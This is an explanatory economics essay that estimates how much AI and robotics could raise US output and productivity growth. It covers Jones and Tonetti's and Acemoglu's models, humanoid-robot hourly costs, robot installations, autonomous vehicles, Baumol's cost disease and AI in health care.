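Jones and Tonetti derive the 19 percent gain "assuming no other changes". In their calculation, AI does all the cognitive work, but the people who used to do it add nothing to the other tasks. This is an extreme form of Case C, in which legal documents are unlimited and the people who used to draft them are idle.

The gain is much larger if those people, and the offices and equipment they used, move to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti don't make this calculation for their two examples, but it takes only one more step. Before automation, the remaining tasks used a share 1 − s of all labour and capital. Afterwards they use all of it. With constant returns, meaning that 50 percent more labour and capital produces 50 percent more, the amount of the remaining tasks rises from 1 to

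Z = 1 / (1 − s)

When X is infinite, output rises in proportion to Z, so the earlier result has to be multiplied by this number:

Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)) × 1 / (1 − s) = (1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

The exponents combine because σ / (1 − σ) + 1 = 1 / (1 − σ). For cognitive work, Z is 1.5, so the gain is about 78 percent (1.19 × 1.5 ≈ 1.78) instead of 19 percent.

Jones and Tonetti don't discuss this where they present the 19 percent result, but they do know the mechanism. They derive the same exponent, 1 / (1 − σ), in an appendix, for labour that automation concentrates on fewer tasks, and they let labour and capital move in their simulations of future growth.

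The next table applies both versions to the sectors above, assuming that AI and robots make everything in them infinitely productive.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of costs | Gain if σ = 0.3: inputs stay idle | Gain if σ = 0.3: inputs move | Gain if σ = 0.5: inputs stay idle | Gain if σ = 0.5: inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (Jones and Tonetti's definition) | 2% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
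| The four office sectors | 6.9% | 3.1% | 10.8% | 7.4% | 15.4% |
| All six sectors | 20.5% | 10.3% | 38.8% | 25.8% | 58.2% |
| All cognitive work | 33.3% | 19.0% | 78.5% | 50.0% | 125.0% |

What happens to the released workers often matters more than the value of σ. For the four office sectors, moving these workers raises the gain from 3.1 to 10.8 percent, while a higher σ alone raises it to 7.4 percent.

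ITIF's claim that automating half of all jobs would double income per person is a special case of the same formula, where σ is zero, meaning people want everything in fixed proportions. The exponent is then 1, so a share of one half exactly doubles income. The calculation assumes that the share of jobs equals the share of all costs and that every displaced worker becomes equally productive elsewhere.

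The 78 percent rise in output from full cognitive automation rests on a demanding assumption, that accountants and programmers could become nurses, electricians and builders and be as good at the work as the people already there. If only two thirds of the released labour and capital found equally productive use, about the share of displaced workers who had a job in the latest BLS survey, output would rise by 59 percent. The assumption of constant returns is also optimistic where land or raw materials are scarce. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more of either, and that institutions may be slow to adapt.

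Even the low figure would meet the minimum version of the growth claim if cognitive automation went that far. Changes on this scale are likely to take a few decades, according to Conversable Economist. Over 30 years, a 19 percent gain would add about 0.6 points a year to growth, and a 78 percent gain about 1.9. The objection that the affected sectors are too small is therefore weak if AI can do most office work in every industry, though it is strong if AI helps only law firms and film studios.

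### Acemoglu's estimate, factor by factor

Nobody expects infinite productivity in the next ten years. For that period, the best-known low forecast comes from the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who applied Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of industries in the 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It multiplies four numbers:

| Factor | Approximate value | Where it comes from |
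|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% | Ratings of how far language models could speed up each task |
| Part of it that is profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | Two early experiments, on writing and customer support |
| Labour's share of the cost of the tasks | A little over half | Industry data |

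The first two factors imply that AI changes 4.6 percent of work, and the last two imply that it saves about 15 percent of the total cost of each task. Multiplying these figures gives a TFP gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. Acemoglu then lowers this to about 0.55 percent, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn and many others will be harder.

*Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Acemoglu still held to that figure and to his estimates that firms will profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks and that GDP will rise by 1 to 1.5 percent. GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity encourages firms to invest. Spread over ten years, the GDP gain would add 0.1 to 0.15 percentage points a year to growth, roughly what CBO already includes in its forecast.

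Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's method in 2024 but, as Jones and Tonetti note, questioned some of his inputs. They estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra TFP growth *a year*, more than ten times his figure. The method multiplies its inputs together, so moderate differences in each produce a large difference in the result. If AI could affect 60 percent of work, half of that were profitable to automate, and the total cost of each task fell by 23 percent, TFP would rise by 6.9 percent over a decade, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's figure.

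Acemoglu's estimate that 23 percent of the tasks AI could affect would be profitable to automate now looks like the most outdated of his four factors. It comes from a study of vision systems custom-built and trained for individual companies. A general-purpose language model can do many tasks without the expense of custom development, and Korinek and McKelvey found that using one gets much cheaper every year. If every task that AI could affect were profitable to automate and the other factors stayed the same, the gain would be about 3 percent over ten years, or 0.3 points a year, before Acemoglu's adjustment for harder tasks.

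Automating a task can be profitable without saving much. If AI does a $100 task for $99, a firm may switch, but the economy gains only $1. Jones and Tonetti prove that when firms automate a task at exactly the moment the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and all the gain comes from later improvements in the machine. The tasks that most recently became profitable to automate may therefore save less than 27 percent of labour costs at first. Prices have been falling so fast, however, that these savings may soon grow.

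The 20 percent estimate for work that AI could affect is also probably too low. It reflects judgments about language models from 2023, before AI agents could carry out long assignments. On Harvey's legal benchmark, the best score for complete tasks more than tripled between May and October 2026, so a rating of what AI can do goes out of date within months.

The evidence against the 27 percent saving in labour costs is weaker. Newer trials in law, product design and advertising found time savings of 12 to 37.5 percent, which is consistent with Acemoglu's number. The exception is software, where the labour in each code change fell by almost half at the company that set out to double its merged changes, though reviewers had to check far more code. If AI typically saved 50 percent of labour costs in the work it could affect, and all of that work were profitable to automate, Acemoglu's formula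 would give a gain of about 5.5 percent over ten years, or a little over 0.5 points a year. That is ten times the published estimate but slightly less than the 0.6 points needed.

Acemoglu replies that the cost of fitting AI into a business can cancel out the saving, and that current models still fail at too much complex work. In the Fortune interview, he says very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. His point about cost still holds in firms where people have to check every result. But models' abilities are changing quickly, so their current failures are a poor basis for a ten-year forecast.

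The method also leaves out anything new, because it estimates only how much cheaper today's tasks will get. A service that doesn't exist yet has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate. Acemoglu thinks AI could help most by letting workers offer things they couldn't before. He gives the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news.

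## Automation in manufacturing, transport and warehousing

Manufacturing accounts for half of the potential gain from the six sectors, but robots can't be scaled up the way chatbots can. When a law firm doubles its use of AI, the AI company runs the same program more often on chips that many customers share. Moving twice as many boxes with warehouse robots requires buying more robots or running them for longer, as well as chargers, floor space and somebody to do the repairs.

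The stock of industrial robots is growing much more slowly than computing capacity for AI. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that this capacity grew by more than 200 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. The world's stock of industrial robots, mostly mechanical arms that weld, lift or paint, grew by 9 percent in 2025 to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the stock would double every eight years.

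A robot's mistakes are also more serious than errors in a legal draft, which a lawyer can delete, because a robot that falls over can injure someone. Agility Robotics, an American company whose two-legged robot Digit carries plastic crates in warehouses, hopes to have a version that can safely work beside people in early 2027. *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, from the market blog New Market Pitch, puts the relevant international safety standard three to four years from ratification. Until then, customers have to keep robots and people apart, which takes up space and rules out many jobs.

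### What an hour of robot work costs

Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost run from $2 to more than $35. *Robôs industriais podem custar de US$ 2 a US$ 40 por hora* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026), a Brazilian summary of a Fortune commentary, reports that the consultancy Roland Berger's $2 estimate covers energy, software, connectivity and scheduled maintenance, but not buying or renting the robot. That omission explains much of the gap. JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12, and early industrial projects can exceed $35.

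Agility's securities filing of September 2026 contains enough detail to calculate the cost of its Digit robot independently. According to Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, a Digit costs about $200,000 to buy and $20,000 to install, plus $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, for a total of about $400,000 over a five-year life.

The cost of replacing one hour of a person's work is then

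C = [(P + D + M × L) / H + w / n] / r

P is the robot's purchase price, D the cost of installation, M the yearly upkeep, L the life in years and H the total hours worked. The robot works at r times a person's speed. A supervisor costs w an hour and looks after n robots. The table assumes that w is $30.50, Agility's figure for the full hourly cost of employing a worker, and that n is ten.

| Hours of work a week | Robot alone | With supervision | With supervision, at three quarters of a person's speed |
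|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | $12.82 | $15.87 | $21.16 |
| 80 | $19.23 | $22.28 | $29.71 |
| 40 | $38.46 | $41.51 | $55.35 |

Agility's projections assume that the robot runs 120 hours a week, or more than 17 hours a day, every day for five years. On a single shift, the robot costs more than the worker even if it is just as fast and needs no supervision. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) puts the single-shift cost near $51 an hour. Agility's prices would give that result if the robot worked only 30 hours of a 40-hour week. Borrowing at 8 percent interest to buy and install the robot would add about $1.80 an hour at 120 hours a week, and three times as much on a single shift.

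Whether a robot saves money depends as much on the wage of the worker it replaces as on the robot itself. Live in the Future, a technology blog, gives an average US warehouse wage of $17.98 an hour, rising above $22 in the main logistics areas, and another of its posts puts a factory worker at $28 an hour. If benefits and payroll taxes bring the cost of an average warehouse worker to about $23 an hour, an equally fast Digit must run 67 hours a week to break even, before the cost of supervision. If the worker costs $30.50 an hour, it must run about 50 hours a week.

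Agility calculates that a customer recovers a robot's purchase price in about 1.1 years. That figure leaves out installation and upkeep. With those included and wages held constant, payback takes about 1.4 years if the robot works 120 hours a week and 2.4 years if it works 80. At 40 hours it takes eight years, three years longer than the robot is expected to last.

Speed is the least certain number in the formula. At a Chinese logistics centre, Robotera's robots handled about 100 items an hour at first and reached 1,200, roughly the pace of a skilled worker, after half a year of adjustments. At the starting speed, a robot that cost $12.82 an hour would have cost more than $150 for each hour of human work it replaced, excluding the cost of the engineering work to improve it. Huxiu found no customer that had published the price, working hours, human interventions and savings for the same project.

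Robots will almost certainly get cheaper. William Blair, an investment bank, puts the current price of a humanoid robot (one with roughly human proportions) at $100,000. It thinks the price could fall to between $20,000 and $30,000 as production grows, with operating costs below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. Hourly costs that low seem possible with heavy use. Based on Agility's figures, if a Digit cost $25,000 and nothing else changed, it would cost $7.21 an hour at 120 hours a week and $21.63 an hour on a single shift. Upkeep would then make up four fifths of the total, so getting near $2 an hour would also require much cheaper software and maintenance.

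### How many machines are at work

Factories have routinely used industrial robots for decades. They installed more than 600,000 worldwide in 2025, including 354,000 in China and almost 38,500 in the US, where installations rose by 12 percent. According to earlier, preliminary figures in the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), US carmakers installed 13,500, slightly fewer than the year before. The US growth came from food companies and users outside manufacturing.

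If each new US robot does the work of three people by running around the clock, the 38,500 installed in a year do the work of about 115,000 people, or 0.07 percent of the labour force. Even if all those people found equally productive jobs, output would rise by at most about 0.07 percent a year, while restoring the historical growth rate requires an extra 0.6 percentage points. To supply that with robots alone, the US would have to install about 340,000 a year, nearly as many as China does. This estimate is too high in that some new robots merely replace old ones, but it also leaves out better robots and other kinds of automation, such as conveyor systems.

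The federation expects worldwide robot installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7 percent a year from 2026. It expects AI to make robots more capable and easier to program, but it does not forecast a sudden surge in installations.

Warehouse robots are routine too, at least in the largest warehouses. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 117,000 service robots for transport and logistics, more than for any other application. Amazon said in 2025 that it had a million robots. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the company's most automated warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, employed about a quarter fewer people than it would have without robots. According to internal plans, automation would save about 30 cents per item by 2027. That is a lot of money for a company that ships billions of items, but only 1 percent of the price of a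 $30 item.

Humanoid robots are still mostly at the pilot stage. *The Jobs Humanoid Robots Are Actually Taking in 2026* (Hale, 2026) estimates that only about 200 do real paid work. Hale is a blogger, but company figures also suggest small numbers. By June, Digit robots had worked 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, about as much as 31 full-time employees work in a year. Robots from the American company Figure spent about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory and moved more than 90,000 sheet metal parts.

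Production is growing faster than paid use. Figure said in April that it had delivered more than 350 of its latest robots and shown that it could finish one every hour, according to eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?*. A factory that kept up that pace day and night would make 8,760 a year. Replacing one million full-time workers would take about 333,000 robots if each worked 120 hours a week at human speed. The factory would need 38 years to build that many. At Digit's current price, they would cost $67 billion. An economy of more than $30 trillion could afford that, so the number of factories and the robots' abilities limit replacement more than money does. New Market Pitch does not expect 100,000 Digits to be at work before 2036.

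Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage than warehouse robots. Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, starting with one truck. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Drivers' pay and benefits make up a little over 40 percent of the cost of running a truck, according to surveys by the American Transportation Research Institute, so removing the driver could save a substantial amount. Sensors, remote support and staff to handle the truck at each end would offset part of that saving.

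Waymo's driverless taxis are well past the pilot stage in the cities they serve and give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. If a taxi driver completes two rides an hour, half a million rides a week is the work of about 6,250 full-time drivers, so the effect on GDP is still tiny. Where a ride replaces a trip in the passenger's own car, it frees up leisure time but doesn't save paid work.

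But on 11 November California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, but it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The freeway problem matters for freight because long-distance trucks spend most of their time on freeways. On long routes they would also regularly meet unusual events such as temporary closures.

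### Why factory productivity has stalled despite robots

US factories have used robots since the 1960s, yet an hour of factory work produces about as much as it did nine years ago. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) index of manufacturing output per hour was 100.4 in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 100 in 2017 (*Table 3. Manufacturing sector*). Output per hour grew by an average of 4.7 percent a year between 2001 and 2007, but by only 0.1 percent a year from then until 2019, according to BLS. Growth has not recovered much since.

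Manufacturing productivity looked more promising in 2025, when it grew 1.8 percent, but it rose in only 39 of the 80 manufacturing industries in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). For the third quarter of 2026, BLS first reported that manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3 percent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). On 8 December it revised this to a fall of 0.5 percent, while raising its estimate for all nonfarm businesses to growth of 4.9 percent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026*, 2026). One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, but the productivity gain that quarter did not come from manufacturing.

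Part of the stagnation is a measurement error. *Product Quality Improvement and US Manufacturing Productivity* (NBER, 2025) summarises work by Atalay, Hortaçsu, Kimmel and Syverson, who argue that producer price indexes miss many improvements in quality. Television prices fell by 15.4 percent a year between 1997 and 2023 according to consumer price data, but by only 3.0 percent according to the producer data that statisticians use to measure factory output. Correcting such errors raises measured growth in manufacturing TFP, but the four economists find that even the corrected rate fell from 2.2 percent a year in 1997–2009 to 0.6 percent in 2009–2023.

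Gordon and Ryu (2026), in *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, attribute much of the slowdown in manufacturing productivity growth to foreign competition. Imports forced some factories to close and reduced the profits of those that survived, which then invested less in equipment and research. Growth in real manufacturing investment fell from 5.0 percent a year in 1987–2005 to 1.0 percent in 2005–2023. Productivity kept rising until 2010 partly because the least efficient plants closed, which raised the average without making any remaining plant more productive.

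Gordon and Ryu's main evidence is that output grew more slowly after 2000 in industries where imports had taken a larger share of the market, with a correlation of −0.69 across 18 industries. Some of that correlation could be arithmetic. If imports stay at $20 million while domestic production falls from $80 million to $60 million for an unrelated reason, the import share rises from 20 to 25 percent. The periods they compare overlap by five years, so this could have affected their result. They acknowledge that imports can't explain everything. Oil refining faced hardly any import competition, but its productivity growth slowed more than that of clothing manufacturing, which lost nearly its whole market to imports. For refineries, they point to environmental rules that discouraged new capacity. They also blame a shortage of skilled workers and research that yields fewer results for the same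 effort.

Higher profit margins are a less likely explanation for the slowdown. Benjamin Bridgman of the Bureau of Economic Analysis reported at an American Economic Association session in January 2026 that adjusting for margins tends to make the slowdown look worse.

Gordon and Ryu's simplest answer is that there have been too few robots, which accounted for 1.1 percent of manufacturers' spending on equipment in 2021. The US had 307 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, up from 176 in 2015, while China's figure rose from 51 to 567. The weak US record is therefore poor evidence that robots don't raise productivity. Gordon and Ryu cite a study by Graetz and Michaels, which found that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. That would be more than half of the 0.6 points the US needs.

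The car industry has by far the most robots, yet its productivity growth slowed sharply. Carmakers first automated the body and paint shops, where the work is simple and repetitive. Final assembly still needs workers, and cars now have more wiring and electronics to fit. Adding more of the existing types of robot therefore brings little extra benefit. AI could make a real difference in final assembly if it lets robots handle flexible cables and parts that are not always in the same place.

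Robots can also be useful without raising output per hour much. Benmelech and Zator, also cited by Gordon and Ryu, find that German firms tend to buy robots when they can't find workers, and then hire more people. In a country whose labour force has almost stopped growing, a robot that fills a vacancy lets a factory accept orders it would otherwise refuse.

### How far could automation lower the price of a good?

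Competition is usually stronger in manufacturing and trucking than in law, so lower costs should reach buyers more reliably. But most of an item's shop price covers things other than factory work. The table breaks down the price of a hypothetical $100 household item made and sold in the US. It assumes full competition and robots that do all the listed labour at half the cost of human workers.

| Part of the price | Amount | Labour included | Saving from robots |
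|---|---|---|---|
| Factory labour | $12 | $12 | $6.00 |
| Materials and parts | $30 | $12 | $6.00 |
| Energy | $3 | – | – |
| Factory equipment and profit | $11 | – | – |
| Transport and warehousing | $10 | $5 | $2.50 |
| Land and rent | $10 | – | – |
| Shop staff | $12 | $12 | $6.00 |
| Advertising, card fees and retailer's profit | $12 | – | – |
| *Total* | *$100* | *$41* | *$20.50* |

Using robots only in the factory would lower the price by 6 percent. Automating trucks and warehouses too would bring the saving to 8.5 percent, adding suppliers of materials and parts would bring it to 14.5 percent, and adding the shop would bring it to 20.5 percent. Even if robots cost nothing, the price would still be $59.

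The amounts are invented, and real products vary a great deal. Labour makes up only about 5 percent of the cost of manufacturing computer hardware, according to research by Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden that Gordon and Ryu cite. If hardware accounts for half of a computer's shop price, free factory labour would lower that price by 2.5 percent. The $30,000 car with $20,000 of bought-in parts is closer to the other extreme. If 57 percent of the factory's own $10,000 goes to labour, which was the average share in the motor vehicle industry, free robots would save $5,700, or 19 percent of the price. Robots that cost half as much as workers would save $2,850, or 9.5 percent.

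In the long run, automation could lower prices further than the table suggests, because producing equipment and energy also takes labour, such as building conveyor belts, drilling wells and repairing power lines. If robots did that work too, the equipment would get cheaper, including the robots themselves. Land, natural resources and profit would make up most of the price that remained after every round of automation. The rent for a shop on a busy street would stay the same, or rise if customers with money left over competed for the same space.

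### Cheaper imports and production at home

For many goods, the robots that affect US consumer prices will be in foreign factories. Imports supplied 97 percent of the US clothing market and 84 percent of the market for computers and electronics in 2018, compared with an average of 28 percent across manufacturing industries, according to Gordon and Ryu. China had about 2 million factory robots in early 2026, and its current five-year plan calls for many more, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

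Cheaper imports raise real income without directly raising real GDP. Suppose an economy of 100 workers makes 100 units of goods a year, keeps 90 and exports ten in exchange for ten shirts. Foreign robots then halve the price of shirts, so the country can get its ten shirts for five units and keep 95. Its people are better off, but it still produces 100 units, so its real GDP hasn't changed. If the country had instead made its own shirts with ten workers, and robots had freed five of them for other work, its people would have gained just as much, but real GDP would have risen. Only this second case supports the claim that automation will sustain US economic growth.

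The distinction matters less when the imports are machines. A US factory that buys Chinese robots at half the price can get twice as many for the same money, and what they produce counts towards US output.

American workers can also lose from cheaper imports. Manufacturing employment fell from 17.3 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in 2010, and clothing production fell by 71 percent. Many of the factories that closed were in small towns with few other employers. People whose homes had lost value often couldn't afford to move, so workers displaced by imports did not simply go to the next most useful job. If foreign factories use robots to undercut the remaining American factories, this could happen again.

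Robots might instead bring production back to the US by reducing the advantage of low foreign wages. Suppose a product takes one hour of work, which costs $30.50 in the US and $6 abroad, and shipping it to the US costs $5. If everything else costs the same, the imported product is $19.50 cheaper. If the US factory used a Digit at $12.82 an hour, the gap would shrink to $1.82. If robot work cost $9 an hour, the American product would be $2 cheaper, while the foreign factory would still have no reason to replace its workers. Once robots cost less than the lowest wages anywhere, both factories would use them, and wages would no longer affect where companies produce.

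Computer production moved to Asia, even though labour is a small part of the cost, because Asian manufacturers were better at refining production processes, had their suppliers nearby and received government subsidies. An American company can buy the same robots, but that doesn't give it a network of suppliers or engineers who know how to start up a new production line quickly.

A tariff can also bring production home, but it can raise prices for buyers. If foreign robots cut the price of an import from $100 to $80, a 25 percent tariff raises it back to $100. The government collects $20, and buyers gain nothing from the robots unless the government returns the money to them. If a US factory then makes the product and sells it for $95, manufacturing output rises, but buyers pay $15 more than they would without the tariff. At full employment, the factory has to hire workers away from other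 businesses, so any rise in GDP is smaller than the rise in manufacturing output.

The International Federation of Robotics expects companies that move production to high-wage countries to buy more robots. So far the US shows little sign of a manufacturing boom. Factory output had appeared to be 4 percent higher than in January 2025, but the Federal Reserve's annual revision in November 2026 reduced the increase to 2.6 percent (Chinn 2026, *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant*).

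## A one-off gain or growth that continues

Suppose AI and robots raise US output by 10 percent over ten years and then raise it no further. This is a level effect. Growth is about 1 percentage point a year faster for that decade, then returns to its previous rate. The fifth premise of the growth argument, that the gains continue year after year, requires another 10 percent gain in each following decade.

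The table starts from output of 100 and assumes growth of 2 percent a year without AI.

| Years from now | No AI | One gain of 10% | A gain of 10% every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 121.9 | 134.1 | 134.1 |
| 20 | 148.6 | 163.5 | 179.8 |
| 30 | 181.1 | 199.2 | 241.1 |

Making the same thing cheaper again and again doesn't sustain growth, because each cut saves less than the one before. If drafting accounts for $100 of a $1,000 service and AI halves that cost every year, the client saves $50 in the first year, $25 in the second and about $3 in the fifth, even though the technology improves at the same rate.

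However, a new technology can take over when few gains remain from an old one. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that the US may have needed all its inventions since 1870 just to keep income per person growing 2 percent a year. If so, steady growth is a series of one-off gains. In a scenario Jones considers possible but pessimistic, AI is the next in the series and only keeps growth at 2 percent for a while longer. That would still satisfy the minimum version of the claim.

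### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the American economist William Baumol described an economy with two sectors. Output per worker rises every year in one sector and never rises in the other. Both must pay the same wage, because workers would otherwise leave for the sector that paid more. The economist Dominic Coey (2025) illustrates the idea with houses and computer code.

Suppose 100 workers make houses and code, and people want exactly one unit of code with every house. At first, a worker can make one house or one unit of code a year. Each coder's output then doubles every decade, while each builder's stays the same.

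| Decades passed | Output per coder | Coders | Builders | Houses with code | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 94 | 94 | 6% |

Coders' productivity rises as quickly in the fourth decade as in the first, but economic growth falls from 33 percent over the first decade to 6 percent over the fourth, and output can never exceed 100. A house costs the same as one unit of code at the start and the same as 16 units after 40 years. Its relative price rises because builders' employers have to match the wages that coding firms can afford, even though builders are no less productive than before. Baumol's example was a string quartet, which still needs four players for the same length of time, although their pay has to keep up with everyone else's.

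The growth of the whole economy is an average of growth in each sector, weighted by the share of spending that goes to it:

growth ≈ share of code × growth in code productivity + share of houses × growth in house productivity

Doubling in a decade means growth of 7.2 percent a year. Code accounts for half of all spending at the start, so it adds 3.6 percentage points a year to growth. After four decades it accounts for 6 percent of spending and adds 0.4 points a year.

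This happens only if the elasticity of substitution between houses and code is below one. If it were above one, growth would speed up.

### Farming, computers and the slow sectors

Farming fits Baumol's pattern well. According to Jones and Tonetti, US agricultural TFP grew 3.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2021, compared with 1.2 percent in private business as a whole. But agriculture has shrunk from about 7 percent of GDP in 1950 to about 1 percent today. Improvement at that pace added roughly 0.23 percentage points a year to national growth in 1950 and adds about 0.03 now.

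Computers improved even faster, and Jones and Tonetti put TFP growth among makers of computers and electronics at 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017. Yet the share of business income that pays for the use of computers has fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 percent since about 2000, so a 10 percent improvement in computers now adds 0.3 percentage points to growth, down from 0.43. Conversable Economist asks whether anyone who knew in 1970 that computing would become 100 million times cheaper would have expected growth to stay at 2 percent.

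Health care, education and government are the slow-growing sectors in Baumol's model. Together they produce roughly a fifth of US GDP, about as much as software, engineering, law, media, manufacturing and transport combined. If their productivity doesn't grow, productivity in the rest of the economy has to grow 2.5 percent a year for overall growth to reach 2 percent. If the slow sectors expanded to 30 percent of the economy, the required rate would rise to 2.9 percent.

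US health spending has risen from 5 percent of GDP in 1960 to about 18 percent, but the cost disease is only part of the reason. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that people choose to spend a larger fraction of their income on medicine as they get richer. He also warned against assuming that health spending's share of GDP will keep rising, since it has fallen slightly in some recent years.

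American public schools had about 26 pupils per teacher in 1960 and have about 15 now, so by the crudest measure, pupils per teacher, a teacher produces much less. Parents wanted smaller classes and the country could afford them. ITIF expects Americans to spend some of the money they save through AI on smaller classes, which would move more workers into a sector where measured productivity hardly grows. Official figures measure government productivity poorly because they often value services at what they cost to provide.

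### Can AI speed up health care?

Diagnosis used to be an obvious example of work that only an expensive human could do. In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the AI correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

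These results count against the idea that health care can't improve quickly, but they don't show how much cheaper it could get. Suppose a hospital stay costs $10,000, including $500 for the doctors' time spent on diagnosis. Making diagnosis free would be a one-off saving of 5 percent. More accurate diagnosis could save more. If it spared one patient in five a useless treatment costing $5,000, the average saving would be $1,000 per patient. That gain would also be one-off, because accuracy can't rise above 100 percent.

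Utah is testing whether AI can replace part of a doctor's visit. It had already let one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, and in October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

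The effect on productivity depends mostly on that schedule. If a visit takes a doctor 15 minutes and approving the AI's choice takes three, the doctor can handle 20 patients an hour instead of four. If the doctor later checks only one prescription in 20, the average time per patient falls to nine seconds, or 400 patients an hour. The state may decide to trust the AI this much even if the AI has not improved.

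Most care is harder to hand over to machines. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep doing some tasks, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night or running a kindergarten class. But research could remove the need for a task that no machine can do. Conversable Economist hopes that AI will speed up work on diseases such as Alzheimer's and cancer. A drug that prevented Alzheimer's would free many night nurses for other work without any care robots, and people might value the extra years of healthy life more than any gain in GDP.

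### How rich can people get while growth slows?

Coey thinks people read too much into the cost disease. Growth falls towards zero in Baumol's model because one sector's output has become so abundant that people hardly spend anything on it. By then they could be far richer than today.

How much richer the economy gets depends on how easily the cheap good can replace the expensive one. When people want houses and code in fixed proportions, income only doubles, from 50 to almost 100. The formula for tasks that become free while workers move elsewhere gives a fourfold rise if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and a 32-fold rise if it is 0.8. Growth eventually falls to zero in all three cases. But a fourfold rise spread over 50 years is average growth of 2.8 percent a year, so a one-off gain can keep an economy growing for longer than most forecasts cover.

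The elasticity can change as well. Recordings turned out to be a good substitute for most live performances, as Baumol acknowledged. Coey expects companies to work hard to find similar substitutes for whatever remains expensive, because the rewards will be large.

Coey also argues that GDP could miss much of the improvement, as it did with artificial light, but concedes in a footnote that real GDP tracks living standards if people divide their spending in the same way at every income level. In practice, richer and poorer people divide their spending differently. Trammell gives an example in which GDP overstates the improvement instead. If horses were the only thing a medieval empire could consume, its real GDP would double whenever the number of horses doubled. With enough horses, its GDP would exceed that of any modern economy, but its people would still live worse than a middle-class American.

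### What kept growth going after 1950

Cost disease hasn't stopped US growth. Jones and Tonetti argue that this is because people have kept finding new tasks for machines to do, even though machines that keep improving at the same tasks add less and less. They estimate that if automation had stopped spreading in 1950, TFP growth in private business between then and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower.

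The calculation starts by splitting TFP growth in two:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline is people getting better at their tasks, plus anything that helps machines and people equally. To separate it from the effect of automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over, which no statistical agency records. They used OpenAI's Deep Research, a language model that searches for sources, to list 100 to 150 tasks that were essential to an industry and that people could in principle do, and then to estimate what fraction of each task was automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

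When machines take over some tasks, workers can concentrate on the others, so output per worker rises even if nobody gets better at anything. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, automation at 1.7 percent a year adds 1.7 / 0.7, or 2.4 percent a year, to labour-augmenting productivity. The growth they are trying to explain was only 2.3 percent a year, which leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent. TFP still grew 1.2 percent a year and capital received 35 percent of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

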